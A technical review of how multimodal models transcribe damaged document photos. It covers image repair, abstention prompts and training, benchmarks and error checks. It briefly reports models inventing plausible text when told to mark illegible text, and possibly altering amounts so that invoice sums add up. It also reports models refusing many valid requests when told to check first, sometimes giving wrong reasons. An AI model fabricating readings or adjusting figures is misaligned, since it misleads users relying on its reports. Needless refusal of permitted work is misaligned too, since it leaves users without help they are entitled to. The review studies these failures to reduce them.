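DocIntent, which Huang and colleagues published in August 2026, lets a multimodal model choose the repairs. Given an image and a question, the model judges whether it can read the part of the page that contains the answer. If so, it answers at once and ignores damage elsewhere. Otherwise it names the damage that most hinders reading and calls a tool for deblurring, dewarping, shadow removal, moiré removal, general enhancement or rotation.

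The model then compares the image before and after the repair. If the relevant text has become harder to read, the model reverts to the earlier image and can no longer use that tool. The process repeats for up to ten rounds, until the model considers the question answerable or has no suitable tool left.

The table shows results on WildDoc, where consistency again requires correct answers from all four photographs.

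| Model | Score without repair | Score with DocIntent | Consistency without repair | Consistency with DocIntent | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0 | 84.3 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 2.6 times |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | 76.5 | 78.4 | 63.5 | 66.4 | 2.1 times |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 76.1 | 81.7 | 63.0 | 69.9 | 4.6 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.5 | 71.6 | 49.7 | 55.6 | 3.6 times |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.9 | 69.5 | 38.7 | 47.7 | 8.0 times |
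| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.5 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 41.7 | 3.7 times |

Repairing the images improved every model's results, but GPT-5.2 with repairs still scored more than 13 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro without them. Changing the model can therefore help more than repairing the images.

Two comparisons suggest that the gains come from the repairs rather than from the extra reasoning that more rounds allow. The same prompt without the tools brought no improvement. When people with experience in document restoration chose the repairs for each question, and the models answered only once, Gemini scored 84.5 and Qwen3.5-9B 72.2, about the same as with DocIntent.

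Applying all five image-repair tools to every photograph in a fixed order lowered Gemini's score from 83.0 to 79.5 and Qwen3.5-9B's from 68.5 to 63.5. Qwen's score on tables fell by 12 points. When Qwen chose the repairs itself, it gained 3.1 points with the before-and-after comparison but only 0.7 without it, so some of the repairs it chose must have made the text worse.

DocIntent raised these two models' scores on charts only a little, by 1.0 point for Gemini and 1.7 for Qwen3.5-9B. It lowered their scores on clean scans by 0.2 and 0.6 points. It has no cropping tool, and it limits the long side of every image to 2,048 pixels, which halves the height of the letters in a phone photograph 4,032 pixels long. A tool that cropped the original photograph might help models read small print more than any of the repairs.

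### Learned restoration and wrong letters

Super-resolution models enlarge an image and add missing detail. Many recent ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually refine it into a sharp image consistent with the small one. If a smudge could be a 3 or an 8, the model may draw either, and the result will look sharp either way. According to *GLYPH-SR* (2025), part of the problem is that training rewards visual similarity and treats letters as texture.

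Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TGSR*, measured the effect by running a conventional text reader on enlarged versions of 847 real low-resolution photographs containing text. The table converts their precision and recall into counts per 1,000 pieces of text in the photographs. Bicubic enlargement, the ordinary method, calculates each new pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours.

| Method | Correct readings | Wrong readings |
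|---|---|---|
| Bicubic enlargement | 221 | 100 |
| PASD | 399 | 268 |
| SUPIR | 366 | 448 |
| TeReDiff, designed for text | 424 | 373 |
| TeReDiff with TGSR | 422 | 173 |

TeReDiff made 203 more pieces of text readable than plain enlargement did, but it also led to 273 more wrong readings. TeReDiff may be acceptable for a search index, but it is a poor choice for account numbers.

TGSR reduces the damage by restoring less where a detector finds text that the model is probably inventing. It pulls those areas back towards an ordinary enlargement. This removed more than half of the wrong readings while losing almost no correct ones. On the smallest quarter of the text, however, only 36.5% of readings were right with TGSR, up from 15.0% without it.

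These photographs show text in everyday scenes rather than full pages. Restoration can help with photographed documents. *DocPristine* (2026) reports that its restoration model raised the score of an unchanged document parser from 78.61 to 83.66. It also warns that errors from an early repair carry over into later ones when several run in sequence.

A better-looking restoration doesn't guarantee more accurate text recognition. *DocPure* (2026) compared its method with DocRes on removing real shadows. DocRes came slightly closer to the true pixel values, but both OCR systems tested had higher character accuracy on DocPure's output. On that output, one system got only 65.69% of characters right and the other 87.85%, so the best restoration method may depend on the model that reads the result.

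Tests of whether restoration changes digits are hard to find. Hu and colleagues break down their results by text size but not by type of character. An organisation can run its own test by photographing documents whose contents it knows, restoring the poor photographs, and having the model read both versions. It should count the critical fields that the model reads correctly only after restoration separately from those it reads correctly only before. For real documents, the unrestored image should remain the reference, because a reviewer who sees only a sharp 8 in the restored image has no reason to question it.

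### Using repeated letters on the same page

A typewritten page contains dozens of copies of each common letter, so a damaged *e* can be compared with intact ones from the same typewriter. This evidence comes from the document rather than from a model's training data.

*Beyond pixels and regions* (2011) presents a method that fills gaps in broken letters using similar shapes elsewhere on the page. It produces smoother strokes when it has a full page to draw on. As with JBIG2's symbol reuse, a damaged 6 can come out as an 8.

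*Improving OCR using internal document redundancy* (Belzarena, Mowlavi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that corrects the transcript instead of changing the image. The program takes the letters that an OCR system has found, groups those with similar shapes, and splits any group that seems to mix two characters. If at least 60% of a group has the same label, it gives that label to the rest.

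They tested it on the Uruguayan archive and on old European newspapers. With CharNet, a weak OCR system, the character error rate in the archive fell by 1.16 points from 33.2%. With Google's much better system, it rose by 0.53 points from 6.1%. They estimate that the program changed roughly 17 of every 1,000 characters in Google's transcripts, correcting about 6 and introducing errors in about 11. That rules out automatic correction, but a reviewer could still check the places where the program and the transcript disagree.

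The method can group badly damaged characters of different kinds together and put rare characters in the wrong group. It is therefore poorly suited to correcting a smudged digit in a critical field when that digit appears only a few times in the document. It also ignores size and position, so it confuses commas with apostrophes.

### Sending bad images back

A quality gate checks an image before the model reads it and prompts the user for a new one if necessary. It works best at capture, while the user still has the paper in hand. Tran Thanh (2026), in *Edges Before Embeddings*, argues that when a receipt is unreadable, asking for another photograph is usually better than making a synthetic guess at its contents.

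Tran Thanh's gate is a small neural network that takes about 7 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. It estimates the probability that an image is sharp or blurred and accepts whichever label reaches 60%. Less certain images go to a person or a larger model. The gate was right on 98% of test images, but these were video frames with motion blur, not documents. Small text can be unreadable in a photograph that looks sharp overall.

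A multimodal model could judge image quality instead, but the evidence is discouraging. In *Q-Doc*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the quality of 4,260 phone photographs of 30 documents from "excellent" to "bad". The rank correlation between their ratings and the data set's quality labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.45 for the best model, DeepSeek-VL2, and 0.13 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was better at judging the severity of a single named fault, with 69% correct on a three-point scale, but its score fell to 48% when a photograph had several faults.

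A prompt that told DeepSeek-VL2 to consider shadows, sharp edges and even lighting raised its correlation only to 0.46. However, the model identified the exact combination of faults in 36% of the photographs with several faults, up from 25%.

These models date from 2024, but DocIntent's results show a similar weakness in newer ones. GPT-5.2 averaged 76.8 on photographs it judged readable enough to answer the question and 47.5 on the others. Its judgement was informative, but many of its answers on the images it judged readable were still wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85.9 and 79.5, so its judgement was little help in predicting whether an answer would be right. WildDoc's inspectors had already replaced photographs that didn't show the answer, so neither result shows how often a model would reject a page that nobody can read.

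A more dependable gate would combine simple measurements, such as the height of the smallest text in pixels and the sharpness of edges in the critical region, using thresholds calibrated on the organisation's own documents. The right thresholds depend on how many good images the gate rejects. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs are unusable, and the gate catches 90 of them but also rejects 5% of the good ones. Users would then have to retake 135 photographs, 45 of them unnecessarily, and 10 unusable ones would still get through. If the second photograph also fails, the document should go to a person, since the fault may be in the original document.

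## Getting a model to mark what it cannot read

When no better image is available, a visible gap in the transcript is safer than a guess. Researchers call it abstention when a model marks a character or an answer as unreadable instead of guessing. Prompting and training can both encourage abstention, but neither works reliably, and both can make a model abstain on text it could have read.

### Asking for a marker

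A transcription prompt should define what counts as unreadable and give the model something fixed to write in its place. For example:

> Copy the text exactly as it appears, including any misspellings. Write ▯ for each character you cannot identify from its own shape, even if the surrounding words suggest what it was. If you cannot tell how many characters are missing, write [illegible].

Using one marker for each unreadable character preserves the length of the value, so "48▯7" shows a clerk that only the third digit is unreadable. The marker should be a symbol that never occurs in the documents, so that software can find every gap and send it to a person. A question mark or a blank space would be ambiguous because it could be part of the original text.

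Telling the model to leave out unclear text is riskier than telling it to mark that text. *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (2025) includes a prompt, mostly in capitals, that forbids guessing and tells the model to erase blurred and cut-off words, partly to keep out text from the neighbouring page. A model that obeyed would drop a half-legible name, and the transcript would not show that anything was missing.

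Models often ignore instructions to mark illegible text and write plausible words instead, as most did in the Uruguayan archive test by Gardella and colleagues. The invented text can look harmless. *CHURRO* (2025) describes a model that recognised an eighteenth-century Dutch page as a letter but could not read it. The model's transcript contained "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter").

Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tested a similar instruction on questions about text in images. They told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain, and scored right answers 1, wrong answers −1 and abstentions 0. On OCRBench v2, a broad collection of reading tasks, the model averaged −0.164, which is worse than the 0 it would have scored by answering "I don't know" every time. Error detectors that don't rely on the model answering "I don't know" did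 better, and the next section covers them.

An organisation can test its own prompt by covering or heavily blurring a few dozen known values and counting how many the model marks as unreadable. The test should also count the readable characters the model marks on undamaged pages, since a prompt that produces markers everywhere is no use.

### Training a model on hidden characters

*Seeing is Believing?* presents a model trained to mark unreadable characters. It also introduces KIE-HVQA, a test set of 400 items covering identity cards, invoices and prescriptions, with 2,000 more items for training. The images come from an existing OCR benchmark, a collection of receipts, and made-up identity cards and documents from an image generator. Software blurred or covered some of the characters in each answer.

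Every character has one of three labels: clear, partly hidden but recognisable, or unrecognisable. To check how damaged each character was, He and colleagues cut it out of the picture and asked GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B separately whether it was visible. An expert decided when the two models disagreed. Cutting the characters out stops the rest of the word from influencing the label, but mistakes that both models made could go uncorrected.

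In one item, damage hid the second digit of a carbohydrate figure on a food label. An untrained Qwen model answered 54.1 g. The trained model wrote 5, then a marker for the hidden digit, then .1 g.

The paper explains the labels with a damaged image of the word "Beautiful". The letters *B*, *a*, *u*, *f*, *u* and *l* are clear, the *e* is partly hidden, and the *t* and *i* are unrecognisable. The model should list the clear letters, flag the *e* as partly hidden but keep it in the final text, and put a space where it can't identify a letter. He et al. want the model to leave out the two missing letters, even though most people would fill them in and be right in an ordinary word, because the same habit would invent a digit in an account number. But a space is a poor marker, since a reader could mistake a gap in a number for a thousands separator.

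The reward $R$ for an answer combines three parts, each of which is the normalised similarity $s$ between the model's text and the correct text:

$$R = c_1 s_{\text{unclear}} + c_2 s_{\text{clear}} + c_3 s_{\text{final}},$$

where the $c$ values are weights. Suppose a model guesses the whole word and lists all nine letters as clear. With one space for each missing letter, its scores are roughly as follows.

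| Part | Correct output | Output of the guessing model | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear letters | Bauful | Beautiful | 0.67 |
| Unclear letters | e | none | 0 |
| Final text | "Beau  ful" | "Beautiful" | 0.78 |

With equal weights, the guess earns 0.48 out of 1. If only the final text counted, it would earn 0.78, so the reward would discourage guessing much less. The paper also gives a second formula, which lowers the reward when certain counts in the output are wrong.

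The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from their rewards. He and colleagues used a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If one of four answers is perfect and the other three guess the whole word, the perfect answer gets $A = 1.73$ and each guess gets −0.58. Training then makes answers like the perfect one more likely and the guesses less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

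If all four answers contained the same guess, they would get the same reward and the model would learn nothing from them. This is presumably one reason He and colleagues first fine-tuned the model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, on worked examples of reasoning about which letters are visible.

### The KIE-HVQA results

The table gives text similarity on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is the mean of the other three.

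| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 7B model, full reward | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |
| Same, reward for final text only | 51.06 | 54.06 | 54.24 | 53.12 |
| Same, reward for clear characters only | 50.64 | 44.15 | 53.34 | 49.38 |
| Same, worked examples only | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 | 52.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
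| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.77 | 33.73 | 26.17 | 26.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 20.02 | 24.19 | 20.37 | 21.53 |

The worked examples account for most of the improvement, and reinforcement learning with the full reward added about 6 points. When the reward counted only clear characters, the score on unclear characters was 13 points lower than after the worked examples alone. Rewarding a model only for what it reads correctly can therefore undo its training in marking what it can't read.

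He et al. describe the 28-point lead over GPT-4o as an improvement in "hallucination-free accuracy". The score averages text similarity over all three parts, including the clear characters, so it doesn't measure hallucination directly. GPT-4o scored only 22.78 on the clear characters and did better on the damaged ones. An inability to read text can't explain this, since the same paper gives GPT-4o 163 out of 200 on ordinary field extraction. More likely, GPT-4o often failed to produce the required lists and tags, which the trained model had learned to produce from thousands of examples.

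The table of results also seems to contain copying errors. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and a model labelled "8B" have identical scores in all sixteen columns, and the 8-billion and 78-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3 have identical scores on identity cards. This makes it unclear how well the small Qwen model did before training, or how much training improved it.

A later study, *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that the format matters. It reused KIE-HVQA to test four training methods meant to reduce hallucination. Without this training, the model had an accuracy of 43.47 and a text similarity of 59.67, and all four methods made it worse. Even the best method, the study's own, lowered accuracy to 31.57, although it slightly improved results on another test of text hallucination. Zou and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the benchmark's long, instruction-heavy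 prompts. Their scores aren't comparable with the 58.05 average, but they show that general training against hallucination doesn't automatically teach a model to mark unreadable characters.

The most reliable result is the comparison between versions of the trained model, because they all learned the same format. It shows that a small model can learn to mark damage when the reward covers both readable and unreadable characters, but not that the trained model is nearly twice as trustworthy as GPT-4o. The check on ordinary documents is reassuring because the trained model scored 542 points on three standard reading tasks, against 544 for the original Qwen model.

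### Requests that the image cannot support

People don't usually warn a model that part of an image is unreadable. They ask for a total or a date and assume that the image shows it. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (Zhou, Wu and Chang, September 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether models notice when the image doesn't show what the user asked for.

The benchmark, VeriOCRBench, has 1,600 requests that a model can't properly fulfil and 200 valid ones. In 400 of the invalid requests, the necessary text is too blurred to read or is covered. The other 1,200 have faults such as a false figure in the question, a reference to "the date" on a page with several dates, or a missing exchange rate. Zhou and colleagues tested each request twice, once as written and once with an instruction to check first whether the image made the task possible. The table shows percentages for blurred text, covered text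 and valid requests.

| Model | Blurred text noticed | With instruction | Covered text noticed | With instruction | Valid requests refused | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.0 | 98.0 | 12.5 | 83.0 | 0 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5 | 38.5 | 95.0 | 5.0 | 67.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.5 | 98.5 | 3.0 | 87.5 | 0.5 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.5 | 99.5 | 5.0 | 99.0 | 0 | 35.0 |
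| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking mode | 10.0 | 94.0 | 4.0 | 88.5 | 4.5 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.5 | 41.0 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 17.0 | 79.5 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 53.0 | 58.0 |

Without the instruction, every model missed most of the covered text, perhaps because a neat patch over a number looks less like damage than a blur does. The instruction helped most models a great deal, whereas asking for a marker worked poorly. One difference is that these requests require a single judgement about the task, while a transcript requires one for every character.

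The instruction also made all the models refuse more valid requests. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests concern text that is too blurred to read and 950 are valid. At the rates in the table, GPT-5 with the instruction would refuse about 48 of the 50 unreadable requests and about 90 of the valid ones, so about two in three refusals would be wrong. Without the instruction, it would refuse only 19 of the unreadable requests and none of the valid ones. The instruction is worth using if a person can deal with the 138 refusals.

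A milder instruction to check only if needed reduced refusals of valid requests in all five models tested. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, these refusals fell from 79.5% to 19.5%, and detection across all types of invalid request rose from 61.5% to 81.3%. For GPT-4o, they fell from 15.5% to 2.5%, but detection also fell, from 81.3% to 61.3%. The best wording depends on the model, so the prompt needs to be tested again when the model changes.

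Models also gave wrong reasons for refusing. With the original instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to 61.5% of the invalid requests but correctly explained the problem in only 7.3%. GPT-5 rejected a question about a commentary box that wasn't on the page, but it said the text was illegible, which could lead a user to retake the photograph unnecessarily.

The detection rates are probably somewhat too high, because GPT-4o judged the answers and counted more of them as challenging the request than people did (136 versus 101 in a sample of 286). The poor results for PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 still suggest that a model built for transcription can't be relied on to object to a bad question.

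### Unanswerable questions about long documents

A model can also invent an answer when every word on the page is legible. Napolitano, Cagliero and Battiloro (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents* with VRD-UQA, a set of 593 questions about multi-page documents. They made answerable questions unanswerable by swapping in other details from the same document. For instance, they changed a question about road deaths in 2009 to ask about 2011, for which the document had no answer.

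Twelve models were tested on the pages, and "no answer" counted as correct. One score counts each page-level answer separately, and the other counts a question as correct only if the model gave no false answer anywhere in the document.

| Model | First collection: pages | First collection: documents | Second collection: pages | Second collection: documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.4% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 58.1% |
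| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.5% | 46.0% | 88.1% | 49.0% |
| o3 | 66.3% | 23.9% | 73.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.8% | 21.4% | 77.5% | 26.4% |

The document scores are lower because each additional page gives the model another opportunity to produce a false answer. If errors were independent, a model that avoided false answers on 88% of pages would avoid them throughout a five-page document only 53% of the time. Models did worst when the swapped detail came from the page being read, since the page then seemed relevant.

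Telling the models that a question might have no answer improved their scores, and adding OCR text generally helped too. But VRD-UQA scores models only on unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every question would get 100%. Napolitano and colleagues therefore can't show whether the warning improved the models' judgement or just made them refuse more often. Results from VeriOCRBench suggest the warning probably did some of both.

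### When a blank costs less than a guess

How often a model should abstain depends on what errors and blanks cost. Let $p$ be the probability that a reading is right, $E$ the cost of an error and $B$ the cost of a blank. A guess has an expected cost of $(1-p)E$, so the model should answer only if

$$(1-p)E < B, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{B}{E}.$$

If a blank costs €1 because a clerk has to look at the page, and a wrong amount costs €50 to correct, the model should answer only when it is at least 98% sure. That threshold falls to 90% if an error costs ten times as much as a blank, and rises to 99.9% if it costs 1,000 times as much.

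The faded surname from earlier had a 96% probability of being Martin. Writing "Martin" makes sense for a search index, where a wrong name does little harm, but not where an error is 50 times as bad as a blank. A digit with a 60% chance of being right should stay blank whenever an error is more than 2.5 times as bad as a blank.

Archives can have good reason to penalise errors heavily. *Lighthouse* (2026), which describes a digital assistant for civil rights archives, reports that multimodal models transcribed handwritten documents fluently but were less reliable on the names of people, organisations and places. Because a wrong name creates a false historical claim, the project prefers losing information to inventing it.

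The same weighting of errors against blanks can be used to choose between two prompts. Suppose that on 1,000 test fields, a plain prompt leaves 15 errors and no blanks, while a stricter prompt leaves 4 errors and 60 blanks. If an error is as bad as 50 blanks, the plain prompt's results are as bad as 750 blanks and the stricter prompt's as bad as 260. The stricter prompt is better as long as an error is worse than about five and a half blanks, even if most of the 60 fields were readable. The scoring in *Reading Between the Lines* treats an error as only twice as bad as a blank, because a wrong answer scores two points below a right one and an abstention scores one point below. That is too lenient on errors for invoices or prescriptions.

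But $p$ is unknown for any single reading, and a model's reported confidence of 98% is no guarantee of its accuracy. A measured error rate for each type of page is a better starting point. In the earlier example of a 1,000-field test, the model got 3 of 900 fields wrong on clean scans and 9 of 100 on phone photographs. At a ratio of 50, the expected harm from accepting a field from a clean scan equals that of about 0.17 blanks, so the model's answer can stand. For a photograph, the figure is 4.5 blanks, so a person should read every critical field on the photographs until the organisation has a way to tell the good readings from the bad.

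## Finding misreadings in a finished transcription

Several checks can separate good readings from bad ones after the model has finished. The simplest need only the text and a few lines of code, while the most involved need a second model or a person. It makes sense to start with the simple checks, because a value that fails can go straight to a person without further tests.

### Check digits

A check digit is an extra digit that the issuer of a number calculates from the other digits, so that software can detect when one of them has changed. Payment cards and many customer numbers use the Luhn formula. Starting from the right, software doubles every second digit and, if the result has two digits, adds them together. These results and the remaining digits must add up to a multiple of 10.

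Suppose an account number is 4817 3066 and a model misreads the 3 as an 8.

| Number as printed | 4 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After doubling | 8 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 40 |
| **Number as misread** | 4 | 8 | 1 | 7 | **8** | 0 | 6 | 6 | |
| After doubling | 8 | 8 | 2 | 7 | **7** | 0 | 3 | 6 | 41 |

The 8 doubles to 16, which becomes 1 + 6 = 7. The sum is 41, so the number fails. The formula catches every single wrong digit because no two digits give the same result after doubling. If two digits are wrong, the second error cancels the first about one time in nine. The formula also can't identify which digit is wrong. Changing any one of the eight digits to a suitable value would make the sum valid, so automatic repair is mostly guesswork.

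International bank account numbers (IBANs) have a stronger check. Software moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (from A = 10 to Z = 35) and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. For the sample German IBAN DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00, the number to divide is 370400440532013000131489, and the remainder is 1. If a model misreads the 3 in "0532" as an 8, the remainder is 76. The check catches any error in one digit and any swap of two neighbouring digits, and only about one in 97 random strings passes it.

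Both checks will pass a correctly read number in the wrong field, such as the customer's IBAN where the supplier's should be.

### Sums, formats and lists

Most amounts have no check digit, but an invoice often contains enough arithmetic to check them.

| Item | Quantity | Unit price | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps | 12 | €3.50 | €42.00 |
| Shelves | 4 | €18.25 | €73.00 |
| Delivery | 1 | €35.00 | €35.00 |
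| Net | | | €150.00 |
| Tax (20%) | | | €30.00 |
| Total | | | €180.00 |

If the model reads €73.00 as €78.00, two calculations fail. Four shelves at €18.25 cost €73, not €78, and the three amounts add up to €155, not €150. Only the amount for the shelves appears in both calculations, so it is probably the error. If the model reads the quantity 4 as a 9, only the multiplication fails, and a reviewer has to check both the quantity and the unit price.

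Ordinary software should do this arithmetic, allowing for small rounding differences. It is better not to tell the transcription model about the check, because the model might alter amounts to make them add up, as models did in *From Recognition to Reasoning*.

Format rules catch impossible values, such as 31 February or a letter in an amount, but they can't catch 3 May misread as 8 May, because both are valid dates. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested format and arithmetic rules as part of a system for financial documents at the Singaporean bank OCBC. The rules added little on three public collections, because the wrong values were well formed and no field had a check digit. The invoice prompt also stated that the total equals net plus tax, which may have encouraged the models to produce amounts that add up.

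Names are the hardest to check. A company can compare a supplier's name with its list of suppliers, but an archive usually has no list of everyone its documents mention. A dictionary check also misses the many misreadings that are real words. In the old Arabic books that Karamolegkou and colleagues used, these made up 44.5% of the words that multimodal models misread, compared with 34.3% for Tesseract and 21.9% for Kraken.

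### Loops and cut-off pages

Some failures show up in the length or repetition of the output. *Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop* (van Strien, 2026) examined the output of 26 models on 2,165 pages of old natural history publications. Nineteen of the models got stuck repeating themselves on at least one page, and the worst did so on more than 6% of pages. On a blank page from 1881, OvisOCR2 wrote the typing exercise about a quick brown fox 1,490 times before it reached its output limit.

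Most services report whether a model stopped because it reached the limit, so it is worth saving that information. If only the text is left, van Strien suggests three checks:

- In a batch, all pages that hit the limit have the same token count. If at least two pages share the highest count, they probably hit it. Using the token counts recorded by the server, this check found all 768 such pages in 20 runs, with no false alarms.
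- If the limit is known, software can count the tokens in the saved text and flag any page within 8 tokens of it. This found 721 of 749 pages, again with no false alarms.
- If nothing is known about the run, software can compress the last 500 characters of any output longer than 3,000. Repetitive text compresses well, so a result under 30% of the original size suggests a loop. This found 736 of 749 looped pages and wrongly flagged 51 of about 40,000 normal ones.

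The third result is somewhat optimistic because van Strien chose the thresholds using the same pages. On a second collection, the check found 392 of 412 loops and raised 75 false alarms. It misses loops that count upwards, since the text changes each time, and it wrongly flags tables with many empty cells and indexes with rows of dots.

A page can hit the limit without looping. On historical newspapers, 190 pages hit the limit, but more than half of them had more text than it allowed. Those pages need a higher limit, while a looped page needs another attempt or a different model.

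None of the three checks catches a skipped paragraph or a short piece of invented text. For example, three other models given a blank page wrote the fox sentence once and stopped. Running an older OCR engine on the same page and comparing the lengths of the two transcripts would probably expose both problems.

### How confident the model was

A value such as an amount usually has several tokens, so software must combine the probabilities that the model gave them. *Native Association* (2026) uses the geometric mean,

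$$c = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_k)^{1/k}.$$

If an amount has three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60, its score is 0.84, which partly hides the doubtful token. For a critical field, the lowest probability may be a better warning. Closed models don't supply these probabilities by default, so users often ask the model for a numerical confidence rating instead.

A useful score should be lower for wrong values than for right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 1 when the score separates right and wrong values perfectly and 0.5 when it does no better than chance.

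The score should also be calibrated, so that about 90% of values with a confidence of 90% are right. To measure this, researchers group values by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that is right. As *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) defines it, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert,$$

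where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ values. If a group has an average confidence of 95% but only 80% of its values are right, its gap is 15 points.

Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tested several scores on 267 fields that GPT-4o had extracted from invoices, of which 27% were wrong.

| Score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.705 | 24.5 points |
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 16.3 points |
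| Agreement among five runs | 0.744 | 7.5 points |
| Classifier using token probabilities in more detail | 0.880 | 18.0 points |
| Classifier using a separate OCR engine | 0.896 | 19.7 points |
| Classifier using all signals | 0.928 | 19.9 points |
| The same, recalibrated | 0.926 | 3.4 points |

The three simple scores are poor at separating correct values from wrong ones. The token probabilities contain more information than their average shows, since a classifier that also used the lowest values and their spread did much better. The OCR engine's confidence, and how well its text matched the extracted value, worked about as well. Kumar takes the slightly better results from the OCR signals as evidence that the document, rather than the model, causes the errors, but 267 fields are too few to support that.

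The full classifier also used image sharpness and a second reading with a different prompt. The first prompt asked for each field by name, which pushes the model to give an answer, and the second asked it to list the values it could find. Adding the second reading raised the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.928.

Kumar also reports that if people check the 20% of fields with the lowest scores, 99.1% of the rest are right. That is impossible with these data, because 27% of the fields were wrong. Even if all the checked fields were wrong ones, at most about 92% of the rest could be right. The 99.1% figure may apply to a smaller group of high-scoring fields.

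Jin and colleagues found similar weaknesses in two newer models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.74, and agreement among five runs was no better. In one case, Gemini gave a form's print date instead of its issue date, with a stated confidence of 94%.

In many of the errors in both studies, the model read the text correctly but picked the wrong value, so the results are only a rough guide to misread characters. *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025) gives more direct evidence because it covers transcription of old manuscripts. The model made 941 token errors, and a low-confidence flag caught only 236 of them. Low confidence is therefore a good reason to check a value, but checking only low-confidence values can miss most of the errors.

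### Probes inside the model

A model's internal state may reveal more about its uncertainty than its output does. Yao and colleagues tested this in *Reading Between the Lines* (November 2025). A language model processes text and image tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from these hidden states whether the model's answer is right.

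The researchers used two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B, on four collections of questions about text in images and videos. They split each collection into 60% for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states over the answer's tokens and trained a separate probe. A vote among the probes from the five best layers then determined whether to accept the answer.

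They compared the probes with eight other methods. The table shows how often each accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on hidden states | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| Model trained to judge answers | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Token probability | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Agreement among five runs | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Model trained to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" | 62.8% | 53.9% |
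| Stated confidence, from 1 to 5 | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Internal similarity between answer and image | 58.6% | 51.5% |
| Attention to the image | 57.3% | 55.9% |
| Prompt to answer "I don't know" if uncertain | 42.7% | 50.4% |

The probes did slightly better than the best baseline. Yao and colleagues report a 7.6% improvement, while the averages in their table give about 6%, or 4 percentage points. The best probes for three of the four collections used layers in the middle of the model, which supports the idea that the model loses some information about uncertainty before the output.

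The probes were much less reliable on unfamiliar material. When trained on charts, maps and web pages, Qwen's probes fell to 53.7% on the other collections, compared with 68.0% for agreement among five runs. When trained on OCRBench v2, the most varied collection, they scored 66.8% on the others, compared with 63.1% for agreement.

These were also hard questions, and Qwen got more than half of those in OCRBench v2 wrong. Good transcripts contain far fewer errors, so false alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose a probe makes the right decision for 79% of correct fields and 79% of wrong ones, in line with its score for Qwen on OCRBench v2. If 20 of 1,000 fields are wrong, it would flag about 16 of them, along with about 206 correct fields. That could still help decide which fields a person reads first. But probes need access to the hidden states, so they work only with models that an organisation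 runs itself.

### Reading the page twice

If two readings of a value differ, at least one is wrong. The simplest way to get a second reading is to run the same model again, but this catches only errors that vary between runs. Jin and colleagues found that many errors were identical in every run, as Marker's "Michaela" was in the DAISY test.

Changing the image slightly makes a second run more informative. In *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) had models read the original crop of each word and four versions that were slightly shifted, cropped or rescaled. Their program accepted the most common reading if at least half the valid readings matched it and the others were similar. It rejected any reading too long to fit in the crop.

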